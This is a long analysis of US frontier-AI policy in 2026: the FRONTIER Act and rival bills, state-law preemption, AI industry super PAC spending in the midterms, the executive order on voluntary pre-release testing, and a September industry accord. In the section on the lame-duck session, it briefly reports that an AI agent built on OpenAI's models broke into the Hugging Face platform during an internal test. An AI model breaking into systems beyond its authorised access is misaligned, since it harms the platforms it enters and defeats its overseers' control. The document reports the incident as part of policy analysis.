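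The government could step in only in an emergency. If the Secretary of Commerce made a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, he could order a developer to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model. This provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the secretary would have to justify the order with evidence. He could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it, each time with a new finding. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

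The same section would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been in force in June, the Commerce Department would have found it harder to use export controls against Anthropic for safety reasons, as it did that month. A developer that feared arbitrary orders might well accept a few audits in exchange for this protection.

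### The clause on state laws

Section 9(b) of the bill barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risks. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases and enforce general laws. A state attorney general could also sign up to receive the federal reports and sue over violations.

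The clause was narrower than the one in the June draft, but it had no expiry date. A court would have had to decide whether the clause stopped California from applying SB 53. The ban on enforcing laws suggests that it would have, but the word "new" suggests that existing duties might have survived.

ARI's strongest objection was that the ban on state duties would begin at once, while the market for licensed auditors would take years to set up. The bill's text supports this. Large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks, and the very large ones would have at least a year after the first licence before they needed an outside assessment. If the clause covered existing state laws, developers would have fewer binding duties in the first months after the bill passed than they had before.

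The narrower clause won over some critics. According to a press release on Capitol Releases, the sponsors narrowed it in response to seven weeks of feedback, and Public Knowledge, which had objected to the draft, supported the new bill. Broadband Breakfast reported that the trade group CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill.

On November 19, 16 days after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with floor preemption, so stricter state laws would now survive. For example, if the revised bill keeps the 72-hour deadline, it would preempt a state's 15-day deadline but not a 24-hour one. Someone would also have to decide which of two different audit rules is more protective, which is harder than comparing deadlines.

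The timing suggests the election mattered a great deal. Trahan no longer needed a Republican majority to move a bill, and Obernolte has not signed on to the new version. But she was also answering five-month-old complaints from her own side. Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats had elected to their fourth-highest post the day before, had said he would reject any bill that made the federal standard a ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

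CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said on December 1 that the goal was a harmonised national approach, not preemption "for its own sake". Federal minimum standards would achieve this only if states chose not to set stricter ones.

### Two rival bills

In early December, members of Congress released two more proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

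| Bill | Who tests models | When the government could block one |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | When it finds a model dangerous; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Before any release, because each advanced model would need approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Before release, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous, or in an emergency |

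Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a licensing law. The SAFE AI Act is a draft by House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. (Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different bill with the same name.) The House draft would have evaluators test models before a company used them internally and again before release. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three. They note that most of it would not take effect for 18 months, though its emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately.

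### The lame-duck session

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The House Science Committee approved eleven bills in July containing most of the rest of the June package, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined bill in December.

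In September the Republican senators Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were negotiating their own AI bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report. The bill would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. One of Reuters' four sources was a lobbyist involved in the talks. The negotiators had published no text, and by October a deal seemed far off. Even so, the bill was a large shift for Cruz, who had earlier backed a moratorium on state AI laws with no federal rules to replace them.

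*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that some Democrats feared Republicans would push through a bill of their choosing in the "lame-duck" session, between the election and the start of the new Congress. Lieu wants to use the same session to pass his AI Kill Switch Act, which he introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. The bill would probably not have covered that breach, because it applies only to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The FRONTIER Act has no general exception for testing, so its duty to report a loss of control could have applied.

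The AI measure most likely to pass in the lame-duck session would limit chip exports to China. The House leaders of both parties support adding it to the annual defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

In January Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will be among the new House members. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would still need four Republicans to pass them. AP reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. If he vetoed a bill, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override the veto.

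### Who gains from the stalemate

Preemption was the industry's main request, and Congress has refused it twice and rewritten it once. But the largest developers have also avoided federal audits, a 72-hour reporting rule, and any statute that would let an official stop a training run because it is dangerous. The state laws that survived require little that the leading developers had not already promised to do, so the stalemate does little harm to a company that can accept those laws.

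The stalemate is less attractive to a company that fears the executive branch, because without a statute the administration can decide case by case which models to restrict and on what grounds. The White House also gains from the stalemate, because any of the three bills would replace some of its discretion with procedures. State governments gain because they keep their powers.

There is little evidence that companies planned the stalemate. The demand for preemption did slow the federal rules, since it was the main objection to the June draft. But the trade groups that backed the draft had accepted audits as part of the deal, which a group that wanted no federal rules would have had no reason to do. Other causes are easier to document. The June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, Trump prefers voluntary measures, and Democrats who expected to win in November had good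 reason to wait for a better bill.

Anthropic's position is unclear. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. Six weeks later Amodei published a plan that would let the government block training runs. He may have changed his mind after the criticism, or Anthropic may have asked for less in private than in public.

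The stalemate may also become worse for the companies. In November Democrats won full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues, and those states can now pass AI laws without Republican votes. As state laws multiply, developers will have more reason to accept strict federal rules in exchange for a single standard. None of the three leading bills currently combines the two.

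## Election spending by AI companies and investors in 2026

The Senate voted down the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025. The next month, a group of technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with more than $100 million in pledges. It supports candidates who want a single, light set of federal rules and opposes those who want strict regulation. A rival network, Public First, was launched a few months later to support candidates who favour more regulation. Its best-known donor is the AI company Anthropic. Both networks spent money on the 2026 midterm elections.

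### The two networks and their donors

Leading the Future passes money to two other committees: Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. Late in the campaign it added a third, Building the Future, for candidates who welcome data centres. Andreessen Horowitz has given the network $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna have given $25 million, according to Citation Needed's campaign-finance tracker, *Leading the Future*. The network's main goal is a federal framework that overrides stronger state laws. OpenAI stresses that it is independent of the network, but its global policy chief reportedly helped to conceive the network, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

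Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First. Its Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, its Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and a nonprofit called Public First Action finances both. The network wants transparency rules for frontier developers and export controls on advanced chips, and it opposes preemption of state laws. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the nonprofit in February 2026. Scripps News later reported that the nonprofit had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Dario Amodei personally gave another $1 million.

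Anthropic gave its money on condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections, according to reporting by The Intercept summarised in HR NEWS (2026). The condition has limited effect, because money that covers the nonprofit's other expenses frees other donations for campaigning. About 80% of what the two committees had raised by the end of September came from the nonprofit, judging by the filings in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). The nonprofit campaigns for transparency but doesn't have to name its own donors.

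Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that he thinks investors created Leading the Future in response to Anthropic's support for state laws (*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, 2026). If he is right, the election spending grew out of a disagreement between companies, and neither network represents the whole industry.

Meta has its own committees, which concentrate on state politics in Texas and California. Meta and Google also fund a super PAC for California's legislative races, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an unsigned tracker, put Meta's spending at $1.9 million by late June, far below either network's.

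### A model from the crypto industry

Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, is also a Fairshake spokesman, and Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* documents other staff and tactics that the two campaigns share. In 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, $10 million against the Senate candidate Katie Porter and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman, all of whom lost. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, thinks these defeats probably made many other candidates hesitate to propose rules for cryptocurrency.

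The method is economical because a few conspicuous defeats may persuade hundreds of legislators to leave a subject alone. But it depends on voters not caring about the subject, since when they do, a politician can gain more by defying the donors than by giving in. Piper argues that most voters ignored crypto but don't ignore AI. Brown, whose defeat was Fairshake's most expensive victory, won an Ohio Senate seat again in November 2026.

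### The New York primary

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target in November 2025. Bores, a state legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, was one of several Democrats running for a safe seat in Manhattan. An early advertisement said laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" and crush innovation.

Think Big spent $8.16 million against him, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). Jobs and Democracy spent $15.03 million supporting him, though counts from around the day of the vote put the figure at about $13 million. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen's super PAC spent another $3.3 million supporting the candidate, which is why some reports put the total spent in support at $18 million or $19 million.

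Micah Lasher won the primary on June 23, 2026, with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. Bores's supporters in the AI and technology industry had outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, so the result is hard to explain by AI money alone. A super PAC with backing from former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting Lasher, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Including that money, outside groups spent about $18 million supporting Bores and about the same amount opposing him or supporting Lasher.

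Governor Hochul, Bloomberg and Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman for whom Lasher had once worked, also endorsed Lasher. In January, before most of the spending, the betting market Polymarket put his chance of winning at 47% and Bores's at 31%, according to Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch*. Lasher won by four points. The $8 million could still have mattered in a race that close, but Lasher's advantages are enough to explain the result without it.

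The attacks may have helped Bores. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reported at the time that he was far from being the frontrunner when they started. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits and that the backlash lifted him (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Calvin has an interest in that explanation, and the polls don't show whether he is right. In March each network gave reporters its own poll, and Public First's showed Bores ahead while Leading the Future's did not, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*.

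Leading the Future gained almost nothing in policy terms. The network had spent $8 million against one supporter of AI regulation, but the winner, Lasher, was another. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them.

It also lost donors. Brockman backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million after the Bores race, amid protests from OpenAI employees, according to NDTV Profit. The venture capitalist Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, indicated in October that he would not give again.

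### What each total counts

Published figures for the two networks differ by tens of millions of dollars, mostly because they count different things.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Money pledged or raised | $140 million pledged | $80 million raised |
| Reported spending for or against federal candidates | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
| Total midterm spending in post-election reports | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
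| Candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The second row covers independent expenditures, which are advertisements, mailings and text messages for or against a named candidate. Super PACs must report these to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Public First's figure combines the spending of its two main committees. The totals in the third row come from NDTV Profit and are larger, probably because they include items such as issue advertising and gifts to other committees. For example, Public First transferred $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. The $63 million figure comes from Public First itself, and outsiders can't fully check it because the nonprofit discloses so little.

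Fundraising totals also depend on which committees are counted. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but NOTUS (2026) explained that this figure included affiliated committees and nonprofits. The main super PAC's own filing showed $50.3 million. Adding the committees' totals together can also count transfers between them twice. In the second quarter of 2026, for example, the main committee moved $20 million to its two arms, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

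CNBC's total of $78.5 million as of October 20 appears to include groups outside these two networks. CNBC found that 74% of that money went to primaries, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

Each of these figures omits some of what the industry's donors gave. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* traces more than $207 million from AI industry sources to federal candidates and committees, including $42 million for Trump. The Brockmans gave $25 million to Trump's super PAC and the same amount to Leading the Future, according to The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* (2026). Donors who want light regulation may reasonably expect more from a friendly president than from a few dozen House members.

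### Why the win rates mislead

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races, and Public First's won 59%. Two of the 48 races were undecided when NDTV Profit published the count, so Leading the Future's final figure could be slightly higher. Leading the Future often backed candidates who would have won anyway, which can raise a network's win rate.

In Texas in March it spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann. Both had Trump's endorsement and won their primaries without a run-off. Public First backed three Texans whose races went to run-offs, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina incumbent who won narrowly. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* concludes that Public First gave up easy wins it could have boasted about to spend where money might change the result. Public First's lower win rate may simply reflect harder races.

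The Intercept analysed FEC records up to October 26 and found that the networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and about $8.5 million on general elections. Only 5% of their direct spending, about $3 million, went to contested general elections. The networks' general-election spending therefore did little to help most of the candidates they backed who won in November.

The 5% figure needs a small correction because Leading the Future spent heavily on one Senate race in the last days. By the final count, it had spent $5.2 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. That was about 8% of all the candidate spending that the two networks reported. Graham lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

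Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, Republicans who had each received more than $500,000, also lost. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, WIRED found that most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost. These losses don't show that Leading the Future's support hurt its candidates, because Graham, Buckhout and Flint were Republicans running in a very good year for Democrats. That also helped Public First's Democratic winners, including Wiener and Manny Rutinel of Colorado.

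Primaries are a better place than general elections to look for influence, since in a safe seat the primary decides who goes to Congress. Leading the Future says it concentrates on primaries because it thinks money there does more to make a candidate known and to shape the candidate's approach to AI. The Intercept instead describes a retreat from general elections once the public's hostility became clear. The network reported $34 million in cash in late October, so it could have spent much more on general elections than it did.

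Even in primaries, it is hard to tell how much AI money contributed to a candidate's win. Advertisements from both networks were often so generic that they didn't mention AI. The Nation reports that AI, crypto and pro-Israel groups repeatedly supported the same centrist Democrats against progressives, so a win for one of these candidates can't be attributed to AI money alone.

### Did voters outweigh the money?

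In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, by survey researchers in Talking Points Memo, reports that voters approved 40 of 41 local and state measures restricting data centres and related construction.

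These numbers are large, but voters can call many issues a major factor, and the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher. Evan Swarztrauber, a Republican technology consultant, told McHugh, Sutton and colleagues (*Big Tech goes down with GOP*) that the Iran war and its effects at home were among voters' top concerns. Rogelberg cites a survey from earlier in the year in which AI had risen faster than any other issue but ranked 29th of 39.

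The best evidence that data centres influenced votes comes from the survey researchers' poll of 1,000 adults in August. People who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This is a correlation, and voters may have taken their view of data centres from candidates they already liked. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area but still voted predominantly Republican.

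Opposing a data centre doesn't necessarily mean supporting tests of frontier models, either. Asked to explain their opposition, 28% of the people in the August survey mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI and its industry. A legislator could satisfy many of these voters by making data centres pay for their own electricity, without imposing any duty on OpenAI or Anthropic.

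The public seems to dislike AI money in politics. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 3,000 likely voters, about three-quarters said that support from an AI super PAC would make them less likely to back a candidate, according to Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026). But voters who see an advertisement about local jobs from a committee called American Mission may not know who paid for it.

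Public opinion probably limited what Leading the Future could achieve, though this does not mean that voters chose a Congress because of AI. Politicians may respond to public opinion anyway. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expects members of Congress to be "much more frightened" of voters than of the industry's spending, according to a syndicated report carried by NDTV Profit.

### Signs of deterrence

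Successful threats are hard to document, because a frightened legislator may just not introduce a bill. The most suggestive case involves Hochul. Soon after Think Big ran its first advertisements against Bores in late 2025, Transformer reported that she was considering weakening the RAISE Act, and she later signed a weaker version. But Think Big had spent only $118,350 by then, it was targeting Bores, not her, and she had several other reasons to want a law like California's.

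Most of the other evidence suggests that the spending did not deter politicians from supporting AI regulation. Doug Fiefia won his Utah primary after publicly criticising AI super PACs. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. The leading bills in Congress became less favourable to the industry over the year.

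Leading the Future also did not go on to target other candidates. Citation Needed's tracker records $8.2 million of spending against candidates, all of it against Bores. In January, Transformer thought the network would probably soon oppose Wiener too, but the tracker shows no spending against him. Bores's defeat, which many observers attribute to other causes, is weak support on its own for a reputation like Fairshake's.

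Supporters of regulation have also used super PACs to oppose candidates, so Democrats may now face such spending from either side. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded in June 2026 to counter the industry's groups, spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, whom Think Big had endorsed but not funded, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. Gomez lost his race.

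It is not yet known whether the money will change votes in Congress, since the winners don't take their seats until January 2027. Their votes alone will be weak evidence of its influence, because the networks choose candidates who already tend to agree with them. Public First spent almost $1 million on Celeste Maloy, the Utah Republican who went on to back the SAFE AI Act draft. She had earlier introduced legislation on evaluating AI for nuclear risks, so she may well have backed the draft without the money. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received $1.1 million from Think Big, wants federal "guardrails" on AI. His votes will be a better test of the money's influence, particularly on any bill that leaves stricter state laws in force.

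Leading the Future doesn't need to change many votes, because stopping a bill is easier than passing one. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, responded to the election results by noting that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans can still block a bill if they vote together. About half of the network's candidate spending went to support Republicans. Spending on safe seats makes more sense than the election results suggest, because a senator who was never going to lose may still take a donor's call.

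## The 2026 executive order on testing frontier models

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on testing frontier models on May 21, 2026. He called off the ceremony about three hours before it was to start, reportedly after a call from David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Twelve days later he signed an almost identical order. The cancellation is the clearest reported case of influence through a phone call to the president, which costs nothing and does not appear in lobbying reports.

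### What the draft asked of developers

The order was a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit software flaws. The Washington Post's *Silicon override* (2026) reports that officials negotiated the text for weeks with extensive help from the technology industry. Officials disagreed about how strict the order should be. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media.

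Some of Trump's supporters wanted more than a voluntary scheme. His former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives signed a letter urging him to make powerful models pass government tests before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, 87% of Republican voters wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security.

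The draft offered much less. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the leaked text, most of which concerns the government's own defences against hacking. The part on frontier models had three elements:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models were "covered frontier models".
- Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
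- The government and the developer would together select those partners, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

A developer could refuse without penalty, and no official could block a release, whatever the tests found. The threshold depended only on hacking ability, so it would not have covered a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The draft also stated that this part did not authorise mandatory licensing. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) call the order about as modest an intervention as the federal government could put in writing.

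In the text, the 90 days end when the developer gives the model to trusted partners. Press reports usually described them as ending later, at the model's public release. A developer that used all 90 days and then gave its partners a month to fix their software would have waited four months before releasing the model to the public. The opponents' worry about delay was therefore more reasonable than most coverage suggested.

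The companies disagreed about the draft. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured it, according to Kahn. But Politico's *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) reports that other industry officials wanted to cut the 90-day window to 14 days. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had spoken on the record the week before about innovating "in concert with the government", but he was endorsing cooperation in general rather than the 90-day window.

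### Why Trump cancelled the signing

In his own explanation to reporters that day, Trump said that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order, that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China, and that the order "could have been a blocker" (Nextgov, *White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026).

Politico published a fuller account the same evening. Sacks had left his White House post in March, but officials briefed him on the order that week and believed he would support it. On Wednesday night he began to object. On Thursday morning he phoned Trump without telling even his own staff and "derailed it", a senior White House official told Politico. Sacks did not respond to Politico's request for comment.

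The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also called Trump. Three unnamed people told the paper that the technology leaders who spoke with Trump had warned him the order could hold back AI. But one of its sources said Musk and Zuckerberg called on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had decided to postpone the signing and before he told his staff the order could not go forward. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* instead puts all three men's conversations with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Semafor reported that they succeeded by appealing to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

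Musk called the Post's story false. He wrote on X that he still did not know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only "after declining to sign". According to Pigman (2026), in *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Meta said that Zuckerberg had also spoken to Trump only afterwards. Both had an obvious reason to deny the story, but their denials fit the timing that the Post's own source gave. Musk and Zuckerberg probably did not cause the cancellation, though they may have helped persuade Trump not to reschedule quickly.

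The evidence against Sacks is stronger. Sources told both Politico and the Post that he had intervened, and he had argued publicly that month that government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist". Trump cited the race with China as his reason, an argument Sacks had reportedly made to him. However, Trump had long held that view, and the officials who blamed Sacks may have preferred to blame an outsider rather than the president for abandoning their work.

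Two other explanations don't involve lobbying. One source told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Four people told Politico that the delay was partly because chief executives could not attend at short notice, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were sending more junior people. The absences could explain why Trump postponed the event, but not why the text then changed.

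| Explanation | Who gave it | On the record? |
|---|---|---|
| The order might cost the US its lead over China | Trump | Yes |
| Sacks talked Trump out of it | Unnamed people, to Cai and colleagues and in *Silicon override* | No |
| Musk and Zuckerberg talked Trump out of it | Unnamed people, in *Silicon override*, and to Semafor | No, and Musk and Meta deny it on the record |
| Trump dislikes regulation | One unnamed source, to Axios | No |
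| Chief executives could not attend | Unnamed people, to Cai and colleagues and Nextgov | No |

Every account of a call changing Trump's mind therefore comes from anonymous sources. The three outlets may also have relied on the same sources, so their similar stories may not be independent confirmation.

### What changed by June 2

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2. Pompilio (2026) points out in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the text is nearly identical to the leaked draft. Only two of the changes could matter. The window shrank from 90 days to 30, and the Secretary of Commerce gained a named role in designing the scheme. The licensing clause is unchanged.

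An unnamed source gave Sacks more credit than this, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), saying that he secured the shorter window, the voluntary approach and a limit to advanced models, and that he and another official pushed for the licensing clause. The order that Trump refused to sign in May already took a voluntary approach, covered only advanced models and contained the licensing clause. Sacks may have won some of these points in earlier negotiations, but in the part on testing the calls can have changed at most the 60 days and perhaps the role for Commerce.

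The government lowered its maximum from 90 days to 30. Industry officials had asked for 14, so they got about four-fifths of the reduction they wanted. On paper the concession made little difference, because the scheme was voluntary and a developer could have offered a single day even under the 90-day maximum. The companies' effort to lower the number suggests they expected officials to treat it as the norm.

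The public may not have lost much either. A shorter window is worse if the testers need the time, but nobody had shown that they needed 90 days. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubt that the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has enough staff to handle a long queue. They note that developers recently released six models in three months. With a 90-day window, the government could have had all six to test at once.

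WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross with reviving the order after its cancellation. Although other companies had helped to stop the order, executives at several of the largest AI companies helped to revive it by telling the administration that it could not put off an order forever, because their models were becoming more powerful.

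According to WIRED's sources, Trump gave his approval once he felt a 30-day window had enough support in the industry. This may be better evidence of the industry's power than the phone calls, because a president who waits for companies to accept a voluntary scheme before he signs it gives them something close to a veto. But this account, too, rests on unnamed officials, and Trump may simply have thought a voluntary scheme would be pointless if companies didn't take part.

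### The warning that voluntary testing would become compulsory

Sacks reportedly objected mostly to what the order might become. Companies might end up needing government approval, which would amount to de facto licensing. A later administration might abuse the system or make it mandatory. Reviews might also delay small updates to existing models.

According to *Silicon override*, White House officials responded that the order would not delay minor updates or bind future administrations. But a future president could introduce a stricter order more easily if the NSA already had a working test and companies had been handing over their models for several years. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, concede that a voluntary programme can become a template for a mandatory one. They also warn that officials who help to choose the trusted partners can favour some companies over others.

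They reply that the government was already involved. Developers had agreements with the Commerce Department for testing models before release. The White House had also reportedly blocked Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies, which Kahn describes as ad hoc licensing of a single model. Without an order, Frazier and Rozenshtein argue, officials would keep making such demands case by case, and a serious cyberattack would lead to hasty and excessive rules.

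When Trump signed the order, Sacks praised it and wrote that it "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). The clause provides only that one section of the order does not authorise licensing, and another section preserves every power that agencies already have by law. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, to force Anthropic's newest models offline. Sacks was right to expect compulsion, but it came from an existing statute, so permanently cancelling the order would not have prevented it.

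The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary scheme. The agencies met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House in early August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not publish the resulting framework and that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this. Because the test was classified and the framework was private, outsiders could not tell what a company had agreed to or whether it had complied.

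### Calls for a slower pace

On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies called on the government to do more. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked it to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

On September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk publicly agreed with him. Two days later, Trump asked on social media when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

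Trump's question is fair to ask of any company that wants rules, but a slowdown that applies to every competitor would not necessarily bankrupt any of them.

Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that AI policy depended on whomever the president had talked to last. Events in September fit that theory less well, because Trump refused almost at once when leaders of four frontier developers asked for a slower pace. He seems to accept the industry's advice only when the advice is to regulate less, which suggests that his own views matter at least as much as those of the people he talks to. But the industry was again divided. Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang played down the danger, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), so Trump could refuse Amodei and still agree with two of the most powerful people in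 the industry.

### The September accord

On September 29, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. Later that day he had lunch with the industry's leaders, and six companies signed a one-page document with him. Its title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). Reports from the time say OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company, although AP named Altman in December. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, were also at the White House that day, but neither company signed.

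The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises to:

- monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry, and make sure that they do not break into other systems;
- give an internal team the job of confirming that these controls work;
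- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same thing;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agree to meet to set standards and best practices, and according to the text, it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. None of the four promises sets a pace for development, although Amodei and the others had asked for that two weeks earlier.

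Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. It also doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standard they should apply. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them, but the question is a good one, because a company could hire a lenient auditor, give it a narrow task and still keep its promise.

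Among the signatories, Zuckerberg called the arrangement a starting point for industry-wide standards, while Musk compared it to "grading each other's homework", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). The text, however, provides for independent auditors, not for companies to assess one another. Amodei said that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion".

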